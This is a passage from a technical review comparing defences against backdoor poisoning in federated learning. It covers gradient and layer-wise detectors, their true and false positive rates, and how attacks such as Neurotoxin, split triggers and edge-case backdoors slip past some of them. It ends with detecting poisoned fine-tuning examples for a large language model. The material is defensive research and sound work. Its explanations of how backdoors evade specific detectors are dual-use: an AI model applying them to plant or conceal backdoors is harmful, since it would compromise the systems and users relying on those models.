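### Who gets a pardon

Once both filters are active, the server suspects any client that either of them flags. It then checks the client's trust score, which is an average over all the rounds in which the client has taken part. A round counts as 0.25 if the server judged the client malicious and as 1 if it didn't. A client judged malicious in a share $q$ of its rounds therefore has the score

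$$0.25q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.75q$$

The server pardons a suspect whose score is above 0.75, which requires $q$ to be below one third. Since the soft filter alone flags at least a third of honest clients on average, a typical honest client doesn't qualify for a pardon. The pardon mainly helps honest clients that the filters flag less often than most.

### Results against edge-case backdoors

The main tests used edge-case backdoors, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. Half of each class's images went to a matching tenth of the clients and the rest were spread at random, so the data were moderately non-IID. Some attackers only poisoned their data. Others also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the shared one, and some of these also scaled their updates. The table gives attack success rates for runs of 1,000 rounds.

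| Defence | CIFAR-10: data only | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: PGD and scaling | EMNIST: data only | EMNIST: PGD | EMNIST: PGD and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.4% | 71.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 12.8% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| FoolsGold | 68.9% | 66.3% | 71.9% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| RLR | 15.3% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 45.1% | 42.1% | 85.8% |
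| FLAME | 71.4% | 72.4% | 76.5% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| FedGrad | 5.1% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

FedGrad was the best defence in every column. Its accuracy was about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on EMNIST, as high as plain averaging achieved when the attackers only poisoned their data. The 8% on EMNIST may not reflect any backdoor, since Nguyen and colleagues note that the rate is about 10% even without attackers in a related test, apparently also on EMNIST.

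The 100% figures for plain averaging are less meaningful because the model's accuracy in those runs was only 10%. The attack ruined the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it.

The version of FoolsGold in this test may also have been weaker than the original, which could explain some of its poor results. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as comparing whole updates, but Fung and colleagues designed it to compare only the last layer in a deep network.

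Nguyen and colleagues also tested backdoors with visible triggers, but compared FedGrad only with plain averaging. FedGrad reduced attack success from nearly 100% to below 0.2% on MNIST, and from 69–93% to 2–6% on CIFAR-10. In one of the CIFAR-10 attacks, several clients each used part of the trigger and scaled up their updates 20-fold. The undefended model's accuracy fell to 43.5%, compared with 72.0% with FedGrad. FedGrad also remained effective across different client data and numbers of attackers.

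### Every attacker and three in ten honest clients

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of FedGrad separately on CIFAR-10, against attackers who poisoned only their data. They averaged the detection rates over 100 rounds.

| Parts in use | Main accuracy | Attack success | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter | 81.6% | 48.2% | 95% | 36% |
| Hard filter | 81.7% | 76.0% | 68% | 35% |
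| Both filters | 81.8% | 3.0% | 100% | 43% |
| Both filters and trust score | 82.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 30% |

The soft filter missed one attacker in 20, yet nearly half of the attacks succeeded. With 2.5 attackers per round, one attacker would have got through about every eight rounds. That was apparently enough, since honest updates do little to counteract an edge-case backdoor. Against this kind of backdoor, a server may have to accept many false alarms to avoid missing any attackers.

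The hard filter alone did no better than plain averaging had in the main test, possibly because it often chose the wrong group. If k-means had separated attackers from honest clients perfectly but the server had picked the wrong group in a third of rounds, the true positive rate would have been 67% and the false positive rate 33%, close to the measured values. The test may also have been unfair because the hard filter isn't meant to work in early rounds. FedGrad's published settings don't include the round at which the filter normally starts.

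The two filters mostly flagged the same honest clients. Their false positive rates were 36% and 35%, but together they flagged only 43% of honest clients, so both must have flagged about 28%. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 58%. The second filter therefore caught the remaining attackers while flagging fairly few additional honest clients, but it did little to help the server tell which clients flagged by the soft filter were honest.

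According to the paper's abstract, FedGrad can "almost 100% correctly detect the malicious participants". It did catch every attacker in the test, but it also had a false positive rate of 30%. With an average of 2.5 attackers and 7.5 honest clients per round, FedGrad therefore excluded 2.25 honest clients per round, nearly half of all the clients it removed.

The model's performance didn't drop much because about 20 clients specialised in each class and others also held some images of that class. Losing a few of these clients in one round rarely left a class without training images.

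### FedBlock: the same gradients without a trusted server

FedGrad assumes that the server is honest. *FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the server with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, where anyone can inspect it and no single party can change it. The contract averages the clients' models, but checking them for poison would take too much computation to do on the blockchain, so other participants, called verifiers, check them on their own computers.

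In the tests, 15 verifiers each checked seven of the 30 clients in a round. They used versions of FedGrad's two filters:

- The first filter uses the same cosine score, without any history, and flags every client above the median. With seven different scores, that is always three clients.
- The second filter applies k-means to the distances between by-class gradient sums instead of their cosine similarities. It flags the group that contains the client with the lowest trust score.

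FedBlock gives a client a score of 0 if both filters flag it, ½ if one does and 1 if neither does. The client's trust score is the average of all the scores it has received, and the contract multiplies the client's weight in aggregation by this trust score. This reduces a suspected client's influence, whereas FedGrad excludes the client.

This version no longer needs an estimate of the number of attackers, but its use of trust scores is circular because the second filter relies on past scores that the same filters produced. In the first round, every client has a trust score of 1, so the scores do not distinguish the two groups. If an honest client gets a low score early, the filter may keep flagging whichever group contains that client.

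Both systems caught every attacker in six tests with edge-case backdoors, in which a quarter of the clients were malicious.

| | FedGrad | FedBlock |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: main accuracy | 83.8–84.6% | 84.0–84.6% |
| CIFAR-10: attack success | 1.0–2.8% | 1.0–3.6% |
| CIFAR-10: false positive rate | 33% | 19–26% |
| EMNIST: main accuracy | 98.3–98.4% | 98.6–98.7% |
| EMNIST: attack success | 7–8% | 6–8% |
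| EMNIST: false positive rate | 32–33% | 16–17% |

FedBlock stopped the attacks about as well as FedGrad and flagged fewer honest clients. (The paper doesn't say which of the three scores counts as a flag.)

FedGrad's false positive rate is almost exactly what we would expect from its median rule. The rule flags half of the 30 clients. On average, 7.5 of those 15 would be attackers, and the other 7.5 would be honest, which is 33% of the 22.5 honest clients. The rate hardly changed between two very different datasets and three kinds of attack, so the number of false alarms seems to depend much more on the threshold than on the gradients.

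The same arithmetic may explain why FedBlock recognised more of the honest clients when Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of attackers in the CIFAR-10 test. The first filter always flags three clients out of seven, so if more of those three are attackers, fewer are honest, even if the gradients are no easier to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues present the result as a strength against greedy attackers.

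When 10% of the verifiers dishonestly reversed their scores, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 58%. When 30% did so, it reached 77%, and FedBlock caught only 54% of attackers. Accepting only clients with a trust score above ½ as verifiers reduced attack success to 0.5%. This works only if the early scores are accurate enough to identify honest verifiers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an open system would need a stronger safeguard.

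FedBlock also completed each round at least three times as fast as FedGrad, because its verifiers work in parallel. But it did not yet have a prototype on a real blockchain, so its fees and delays in practice are still unknown.

Privacy is a larger concern. Each client must store a copy of its model where verifiers can download it, and in principle anyone can be a verifier. The last-layer gradient reveals which labels a client trained on, so although FedBlock removes the need to trust a single server, it exposes those labels to many strangers.

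### Later detectors and the missing independent test

FedBlock's comparison partly confirms FedGrad's results, but it isn't independent, since the two papers share three authors. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) offers a rough comparison with other detectors, although its results for the handwriting dataset FEMNIST don't include FedGrad. FLAME flagged 39.3% of honest clients there, and DeepSight, which also inspects the last layer, flagged 25.6%, so FedGrad's 30% is not unusual. Its perfect detection of edge-case attackers is unusual, however. Of the six detectors that *BackFed* tested against an edge-case attack, DeepSight did best, catching 56.7% of the malicious updates, while FLAME caught 7.0%. The datasets and settings differ, so this doesn't contradict FedGrad's results, but it makes an independent test more important.

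Later designs do more to reduce false alarms. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) also combines two layers of detection, and adds a "Pardon module" that readmits honest clients from the group the server flagged as suspicious.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a defence for networks without a central server. Each participant tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger from every model that its neighbours send. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found, and rejects the model only if their findings confirm its own. Honest models produce random-looking false triggers that differ from one observer to the next, whereas a real trigger looks similar to all of them. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, rejecting every suspicious model stopped the attack but discarded 82% of all updates. Requiring confirmation reduced that to 14%, with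 an attack success rate of 6.9%.

FedGrad does the reverse, treating a client as suspicious when either filter flags it. In its separate test of the filters, the hard filter caught only 68% of the attackers, so requiring both filters to agree would have missed at least 32%. ARGUS can wait for agreement because a real trigger is something specific that its observers can agree on. But Biswas and colleagues designed it for small patches added to an image, and an unedited photograph of a Southwest plane contains no such patch.

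## The case for looking beyond the last layer

A backdoored network has to recognise the trigger and give the attacker's label. The last layer can only do the second. It computes its scores from the features $h$, so if an image of a dog with the trigger and one without it produce the same features, they get the same label. Some earlier layer therefore has to respond to the trigger.

An attack can even succeed by changing only the earlier layers. Suppose a two-class model has the weight rows (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for horses, with no biases. An ordinary dog produces the features (3, 1), so it scores 3 as a dog and 1 as a horse. If the earlier layers learn to turn a dog with the trigger into the features (1, 3), the model will classify it as a horse, although the last layer hasn't changed. A server that inspected only the last layer would detect nothing unusual. Several research groups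 therefore argue that a detector should examine many layers, or find out which ones an attack has affected, instead of assuming it's the last one.

### Which layers carry a backdoor

In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) located backdoors by swapping layers between models. They trained a clean model, then trained a copy of it further on poisoned data. They replaced one layer of the poisoned copy at a time with its clean version and measured how far attack success fell. Starting with the layers that mattered most, they then moved poisoned layers into the clean model until the attack worked at least 95% as well as in the poisoned copy. They call the moved layers "backdoor-critical".

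| Model and task | Critical layers | Is the last layer critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | The layer before the last | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, trigger is a small shape | About 9% of layers | Yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, trigger is a photo filter | Three convolutional layers (7%) | No |
| BERT and DistilBERT, sentiment of film reviews | Attention and linear layers, mostly near the output | No |
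| Two-layer LSTM, next-word prediction | Only the encoder, which turns words into vectors | No |

The small network is weak evidence because the layer before the last holds more than 98% of its weights. The other rows are more convincing. With ResNet-18, the last layer was critical when the trigger was any of the three small shapes, but not when it was a filter that alters the whole image. When a second neural network generated the triggers, 17 layers (41%) were critical. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which layers will carry the backdoor.

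However, a detector has to examine the layer where poisoned training is visible, and the backdoor may not depend on that layer. A false label keeps the last-layer gradient large until the model learns that label, so a client that trains normally on poisoned data will change its last layer even if the backdoor would work without that change.

Zhuang and colleagues found evidence for this distinction when they compared the critical layers of poisoned ResNet-18 models with the same layers of honest ones. The last layer was easy to tell apart, while the critical convolutional layers hardly deviated. When the server filtered each layer separately with Multi-Krum, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time on IID data because the poisoned convolutional layers got through. A server that rejected all of a client's layers based on the last one might have stopped the attack.

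### Counting the layers that look unusual

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to test them all. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*, introduced an early scheme of this kind, Federated Layer Detection. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each layer, it gives every client an outlier score, which compares how closely the client's weights connect to their neighbours with how closely those neighbours connect to theirs.
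2. It finds the median score for the layer and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median.
3. It flags a client in that layer if the client's score is at least three MADs from the median.
4. It rejects any client that it has flagged in at least half of the layers.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, step 3 would flag about 4% of honest clients in any one layer, and few honest clients would be flagged in at least half of the layers by chance. But the layers aren't independent. A client with unusual data will probably look unusual in many of them.

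Lin and colleagues tested FLD on CIFAR-10 against attackers who trained their models to stay close to the shared one. Attack success was 96.7% without a defence, 99.0% with FoolsGold, 7.0% with FLAME and zero with FLD, while main accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the model trained without an attack. FLD also reduced the success of an edge-case backdoor from 76.0% to 7.1%. Against label flipping, it raised accuracy on the attacked class, planes, from 0.5% to 96.5%. Lin and colleagues don't report true or false positive rates.

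The rule in step 4 is hard to reconcile with the findings on critical layers. Zhuang and colleagues varied the learning rate and length of training, and never found more than ten critical layers among the 62 in ResNet-18 (a count that includes biases). If a poisoned update were unusual only in those ten, FLD would accept it. FLD's good results suggest that ordinary poisoned training also disturbs many layers that aren't critical to the backdoor.

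*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count in over-the-air federated learning, where clients transmit at the same time and their radio signals add up. This saves bandwidth, but the server receives only the total, as with secure aggregation. The paper's scheme, Trust-Then-Inspect (TTI), therefore has two stages.

In the first stage, each client reports a few statistics about its update. For images, these are the update's cosine similarity to the shared model, its length relative to that model, and the share of its squared length that lies in the largest 1% of entries. The server combines these statistics into a trust score for each client. The half with the highest scores transmit together, the lowest fifth are excluded, and the remaining 30% must upload their updates individually.

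In the second stage, the server inspects those individual uploads layer by layer. It describes each layer by its length, the signs and distribution of its entries, and its distance and angle from the trusted clients' average. For each layer, it then splits the clients into two clusters and decides which one is honest, mainly by the cluster's closeness to the trusted average and its members' reputation. A client passes if it falls into the honest cluster in at least 60% of the layers. After a warm-up period, the server also removes clients that it has seldom accepted.

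With six attackers among 20 clients, TTI reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 77–96% to 9–11% for a small network, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. But the first stage relies on clients to report their statistics honestly, and Ma and colleagues assume that a trusted interface prevents them from lying. The first stage also rejects four clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

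### Inspecting the whole update

AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) present in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, doesn't separate the layers. It makes two checks on each client's whole update $\Delta_i$:

- **Direction.** The server computes the cosine similarity between $\Delta_i$ and the current shared model $\theta$.
- **Signs.** For each parameter, the server finds the sign that most updates share. It then takes the 30% of parameters that client $i$ changed most and computes the share of them whose sign agrees with the majority.

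For each check, the server measures how far a client's value $x_i$ lies from the median in standard deviations, and rejects the client if

$$\frac{|x_i - \text{median}|}{\sigma} > 1$$

Finally, it shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length.

The limit of one standard deviation is strict. If honest clients' values followed a normal distribution, about 32% would fail each check, and 53% would fail at least one if the checks were independent. Attackers with extreme values increase $\sigma$, so fewer honest clients fail. The false positive rate may therefore be highest when the attackers are hardest to detect.

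Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On IID CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 2.2% over three kinds of backdoor, compared with 42.6% for FoolsGold and 61.7% for plain averaging. In a larger test with 100 clients, of whom 20 took part in each round, AlignIns held attack success to 0.9% on IID data and 1.9% on non-IID data. FoolsGold let nearly every attack succeed in both cases. (The paper also says that RLR classified 49.7 percentage points fewer triggered images correctly than AlignIns did. Its detailed results give a gap of about 10 points. The wrong figure seems to come from copying plain averaging's result into RLR's row.)

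### Choosing the layers where clients disagree

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to find the affected layers afresh in every round. For each layer $\ell$, the server computes the average cosine distance between the updates of all $N$ clients:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

It divides each $d_\ell$ by the median over all layers and keeps the five layers with the highest values. The idea is that attackers and honest clients update these layers in different directions.

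However, the measure doesn't distinguish malicious clients from honest ones. With four attackers among 20 clients, there are 190 pairs, of which 120 are two honest clients and only 64 are an attacker and an honest client. If honest clients hold different classes, the differences between them could determine which layers the server picks. The last layer would then be a likely choice even without an attack.

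The server next clusters the clients by their updates to the five chosen layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster. To correct mistakes, a second stage scores each client with the same formula as FedGrad's soft filter, but on a fixed group of middle and late layers that includes the last one, and averages the scores over many rounds. Clients with unusually high scores lose their trusted status, and suspects with low scores gain it. In the paper's explanation, however, honest clients score high and attackers low, which is the same confusion about the sign as in FedGrad.

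When FedSurrogate finally judges a client malicious, it replaces the client's five chosen layers with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the rest of the update, and gives the altered update a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. If the server catches all four attackers and wrongly suspects nobody, the altered updates make up about 7% of the total weight. Keeping the other layers preserves what the client learned about the main task, but it also keeps any poison in layers where clients hardly disagree, such as the critical convolutional layers in the ResNet-18 measurement.

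The next table shows results on non-IID CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Four of the 20 clients were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data. In the second attack, each attacker used only part of the trigger. The third, Neurotoxin, changes only parameters that honest clients rarely alter. The last column gives the range over the three attacks.

| Defence | Part inspected | Attack success: full trigger | Attack success: split trigger | Attack success: Neurotoxin | False positive rate |
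|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | 99.8% | 46.4% | 99.5% | – |
| FoolsGold | Last layer | 70.4% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 33–42% |
| FedGrad | Mainly the last layer | 0.9% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 54–98% |
| FLAME | Whole model | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 32% |
| AlignIns | Whole update | 87.8% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 40–42% |
| FedSurrogate | Five chosen layers, then a fixed group | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 5–9% |

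FedSurrogate's main advantage is its low false positive rate. FLAME stopped the attacks about equally well, but it rejected a third of honest clients, and its main accuracy averaged 83.3%, compared with 87.7% for FedSurrogate. FedSurrogate kept attack success under the full trigger below 1.6% until more than 35% of clients were malicious, but it reached 74.9% when 45% were. When attackers poisoned only the critical layers, FedSurrogate still caught 95.5% of them, though its false positive rate rose to 16.4%.

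These results also test FedGrad independently, though not on the edge-case backdoors it was mainly tested on. It caught every attacker who used the full or split trigger but also flagged more than half of the honest clients. Under Neurotoxin, it flagged 1% of the attackers and 98% of the honest clients. FedGrad therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly but rejected the wrong one, whereas a detector that could not distinguish them would have flagged both at similar rates. This failure is poor evidence that the last layer lacked a signal, and more likely comes from how FedGrad decides which group is honest.

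Attack success against AlignIns was 86 percentage points higher here than the 1.7% that Xu and colleagues, who developed it, measured on non-IID CIFAR-10. Both tests had 20 clients, four attackers and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. But Xu and colleagues used a smaller network and attackers who poisoned half of their data, which may have made the attackers easier to spot. Such a large gap between similar tests is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of these defences.

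### Does inspecting more layers help?

Supporters of last-layer detection reply that the other layers mostly add unrelated parameters that obscure the signal (FL-Defender's dilution argument), and that comparing them takes longer. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, but with ten classes its last layer has only 5,130. Comparing every pair among 20 clients takes roughly two billion multiplications for whole updates and one million for last layers.

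That difference is small compared with the computation needed to train the network. A round of TTI took 20.9 seconds, compared with 18.5 and 17.1 seconds for two over-the-air defences that don't inspect individual layers. The objection about dilution is more serious, and three experiments test it by varying how much the server inspects while keeping the attack the same.

Ma and colleagues replaced TTI's layer-by-layer inspection with an inspection of the whole update:

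| Attack | Attack success: layer by layer | Attack success: whole update |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates, within a limit | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Updates kept close in distance | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Updates kept close in direction | 9.3% | 11.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 11.2% | 62.1% |

Separating the layers made little difference against the first three attacks, perhaps because the first stage had already removed most of the attackers. It made a large difference against Neurotoxin, whose small changes are easy to miss when the update is examined as a whole.

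Lin and colleagues tested FLD on CIFAR-10 at different rates of data poisoning, once with the layers kept separate and once with all the weights joined into one long list. With the joined list, backdoors got through at some rates. Attack success first rose as the attackers poisoned more of their data, then fell as their updates became easier to detect. The paper shows these results only in a graph.

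Xu and colleagues varied the share of parameters used in AlignIns's sign check. With IID data, the share hardly mattered. With non-IID data, and without the final shortening step, attack success was 47.0% when the server checked the 30% of parameters that had changed most, 77.9% with 50% and 61.8% with 70%. The smallest share worked best, which fits the dilution argument, but 70% worked better than 50%. Adding the shortening step to the 30% check had a larger effect than changing the share, reducing attack success from 47.0% to 1.7%.

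In all three experiments, a narrower view worked better than one that mixes everything together. This supports the dilution argument, but none of them tested inspecting only the last layer, so they can't show that the earlier layers are needed. Ma and colleagues even justify their layer-by-layer inspection by saying that backdoors often concentrate in the final classifier layers, which is a reason to inspect those layers first.

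FedSurrogate's comparison with FedGrad comes closer to testing whether searching for layers is better than using the last one, but the two systems also differ in many other ways, and Abacha and colleagues don't report which five layers the server picked. A more informative test would run FedSurrogate's clustering once on its five chosen layers and once on the last layer alone, with the same attackers and no other changes. So far, the direct comparisons favour separating the layers over pooling them, but don't show whether searching for layers is better than using the last one.

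### Models whose last layer reveals little

In some systems, the last layer is a poor place to look. If the developers freeze it, which is common when clients adapt a pre-trained model, every client's update to it is zero. The update is also zero when clients train only adapters, which are small modules added inside a large language model. Zhuang and colleagues leave the search for critical layers in adapters to future work. In some personalised systems, each client keeps its own last layer and never sends it.

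A frozen last layer doesn't hide the labels completely. The method Zhang and Chow used against encrypted last layers could help a defender here, because the server knows the frozen weights exactly. It would work only if the layer below is trainable and its update reveals the gradient with respect to the features.

That workaround can't be used for a model with no fixed set of classes. A face-recognition system, for example, may turn each photograph into a list of numbers and compare the lists, so that it can recognise people who weren't in the training data. Such a model has no row for a source or target class, so methods that search for one, such as LFighter, can't be applied to it. Defences that compare whole layers, such as FLD, could still run on it.

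Next-word predictors fall in between. Their last layer has a row for each word, but there can be tens of thousands of words, and one person's messages contain only a small share of them. Honest clients would then differ in many rows because they write about different things. In the LSTM that Zhuang and colleagues examined, the backdoor was in the first layer, which takes in the words.

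## Finding individual poisoned examples by their gradients

A federated server has to judge all of a client's data from one update, but someone who holds the data can compute a separate gradient for each example, so the gradients of clean examples don't obscure those of poisoned ones.

Finding individual poisoned examples suits a company that has downloaded a training set from the internet, or an honest client that isn't sure its own data is clean. The defender can delete the poisoned examples and train on the rest, whereas a server that rejects a client also loses that client's clean data.

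### What the error adds, and when

One example's weight gradient in the last layer is, as derived earlier, the outer product of its error $p - y$ and its features $h$. Many older filters look only at the features. Two pictures of dogs can have nearly identical features although one has the label "horse", and a filter that ignored the labels would treat them alike. Their errors point in different directions, so their gradients do too. (Feature filters usually work class by class, which takes the label into account but not how strongly the model disagrees with it.)

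As with GradScore, the length of the error reveals false labels only once the model has learned the real task, and it shrinks again once the model has fitted those labels too. The best time to measure it is therefore between these two points. That period can be short, because models often learn simple backdoors within a few epochs.

### EPIC: removing isolated examples

Timing is central to EPIC, an early defence from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022). It is designed for attacks that slightly alter some training pictures, but keep their correct labels, so that the model misclassifies one particular test picture. The altered pictures look normal. Removing the examples with the highest loss doesn't help, since most of those are clean.

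To succeed, an altered picture must produce a gradient like that of the chosen test picture with the wrong label. The altered pictures start from different originals, so during training their gradients move away from their own class and also from each other. EPIC looks for this isolation:

1. The defender trains normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For each example, the defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input. This is $W^\top(p - y)$, which depends on the features only through the prediction.
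3. In each class, the defender selects a set of representative examples, 10% to 30% of the data in total, so that the others each have a similar gradient to one of them.
4. The defender drops every representative that is nobody else's closest match, and repeats the procedure every few epochs.

On CIFAR-10, the Gradient Matching attack succeeded in 45% of 100 test cases without a defence and in 1% with EPIC. EPIC also reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3% and added 10 to 32 minutes to a 78-minute training run. It was less effective against a backdoor with a hidden trigger, reducing attack success from 78.5% to 11.6%. It would probably work poorly against an ordinary backdoor, because the many poisoned examples share a trigger and a label and are therefore unlikely to be isolated.

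### AGPD: the spread of directions within a class

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (AGPD), train a model on the suspect data. Once the model has learned the backdoor, they measure how each example's score for its labelled class would change if a given layer's activations (its outputs) changed. In a convolutional layer, they average this gradient over positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel. The gradient is of the score instead of the loss, so it doesn't contain the factor $p - y$ and doesn't vanish once the model has fitted the example.

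The model gives the target label both to real members of the class and to images with the trigger, but for different reasons. Their gradients should therefore point in different directions, which makes the directions in the target class more spread out than in a clean class. AGPD measures this as follows:

1. For each class and layer, the defender takes one image known to be clean and computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between its gradient and that of every example $i$ in the class.
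2. The defender finds the example with the lowest similarity and computes the similarity $d_i$ between that example's gradient and every other.
3. The spread of the class is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - d_i)^2}$$

4. The defender compares the classes using the median of $\rho$ and its median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$z_k = \frac{\rho_k - \text{median}}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

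5. In the layer with the highest $z$, any class with a value of at least $e^2 \approx 7.4$ counts as a target class.
6. Within a target class, the defender gives each example the score

$$s_i = \frac{1 - d_i}{(1 - d_i) + (1 - c_i)}$$

and removes those below 0.05. The defender then finds a new farthest example and repeats this until none are left. Finally, the defender goes back to the point where the scores were changing least and treats only the examples removed before it as poisoned.

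Suppose all clean gradients in a class point the same way and all poisoned ones are perpendicular to them. Then a clean example has $c_i = 1$ and $d_i = 0$, and a poisoned one has $c_i = 0$ and $d_i = 1$. The spread is 1. Clean examples score 1 and poisoned ones score 0, so the filter separates them perfectly.

The spread would still be 1 if the class contained only one perpendicular example. A single badly mislabelled picture could therefore make a clean class look like a target. Yuan and colleagues also describe a version that averages over many of the farthest examples, which should reduce this risk.

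When the attacker targets every class, no class stands out from the rest, so AGPD uses a fixed limit of 0.3 for the spread.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attackers poisoned 10% of the data, or 5% if they kept the correct labels. This table gives the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) for examples, not clients, averaged over the attacks.

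| Detector | What it examines | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-10: FPR | Tiny ImageNet: TPR | Tiny ImageNet: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Activations | 6.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| SCAn | Activations | 72.8% | 0.6% | 79.1% | 0.0% |
| Cognitive distillation | Parts of the image that determine the prediction | 76.8% | 32.2% | 84.2% | 34.6% |
| AGPD | Gradients with respect to activations | 96.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

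AGPD's lowest true positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 88.3%, against an attack that gives each image a different trigger. This attack still succeeded 9.7% of the time on a new model trained on the filtered data, while the other eight attacks in the retraining test each succeeded less than 5% of the time. AGPD's true positive rate averaged 99.6% on photographs of textures, 93.8% on traffic signs and 98.2% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

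The gradients separated clean from poisoned examples better than the activations did for all eight attacks in the comparison. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, the gradients scored 0.70 and the activations 0.49 when the trigger was blended into the whole image. The difference was only 0.01 for the attack that used a different trigger in each image.

The defender needs some images known to be clean. The main tests used ten per class, but one per class was enough to find over 90% of the poisoned images for many attacks. The check took about five minutes on CIFAR-10, not counting model training.

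Separation was usually greatest in the later convolutional layers, but AGPD can't use the input to the last layer, $h$. The score for class $y$ is $W_y \cdot h + b_y$, so its gradient with respect to $h$ is $W_y$ for every example with that label, and the spread is zero. Gradients can differ between examples only in layers that have a nonlinear computation between them and the score.

### The layer where the features differ most

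Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li reach a similar conclusion about layers from features alone in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*. At each layer of networks with a backdoor, they compared the features of clean and triggered images with the average features of clean images from the target class.

In the second half of the network, clean members of the class moved towards the average first. Triggered images stayed further away until a late layer responded to the trigger, and then they moved closer too. The gap was therefore widest at some layer in the second half. Most earlier detectors use the layer just before the final fully connected layers, but the gap was not always widest there. In one network for traffic signs, clean and triggered images had similar features by that layer. If their features and predictions are both the same, their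 last-layer gradients are the same too, so using the prediction error as well as the features wouldn't help.

The resulting detector finds the layer in which clean images move most sharply towards their class average. It adds up an image's cosine similarities to that average in this layer and the two before it. It flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for clean images. The detector found 98.1% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%. On traffic signs, activation clustering found only 24.7%.

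Jebreel and colleagues use the detector to block suspicious inputs to a finished model, not to clean a training set. At a false positive rate of 5.9%, a car that reads traffic signs would reject about one legitimate image in 17.

### Token rows instead of class rows

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its output layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, that makes 32,000 rows of 4,096 weights, or 131 million numbers. For an answer of $m$ tokens, the output layer's gradient is an average of outer products:

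$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}(p_t - y_t)\,h_t^\top$$

Suppose an attacker ends some answers with an instruction to click on a malicious link. A pre-trained model assigns a low probability to "click" after the name of a city, so every poisoned example produces a large gradient in the row for "click". Clean answers produce their largest gradients in other rows, which vary with the question. The gradients of the poisoned examples therefore resemble one another, like those of FoolsGold's sybils.

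Computing the gradients before fine-tuning also helps, because a pre-trained model can already do much of the real task but hasn't been trained on the attack. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the exact expected answer to between 29% and 65% of the questions in four datasets. The defender can use the output layer's gradient even if fine-tuning will leave that layer frozen, because computing it requires only the model and the data.

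GraCeFul, from Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, does this before fine-tuning begins:

1. The defender computes the output layer's gradient for each example.
2. A discrete cosine transform rewrites this matrix as a sum of waves. The defender keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves about two million numbers.
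3. PCA, fitted to all the examples, reduces these to 32 numbers.
4. The defender splits the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discards the smaller one.

The last step assumes that most of the data are clean. It would also discard some data from a dataset without any poison.

Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the examples in each of four question-answering datasets. The three triggers were rare tokens, a whole sentence, and words in two separate parts of the prompt. The baseline is CUBE, which fine-tunes a model on the poisoned data and clusters its internal features. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The ranges cover the results for the three triggers.

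| Dataset | CUBE: TPR | CUBE: F1 | GraCeFul: TPR | GraCeFul: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 40–50% | 87–89% | 93–94% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 36–39% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 25–70% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
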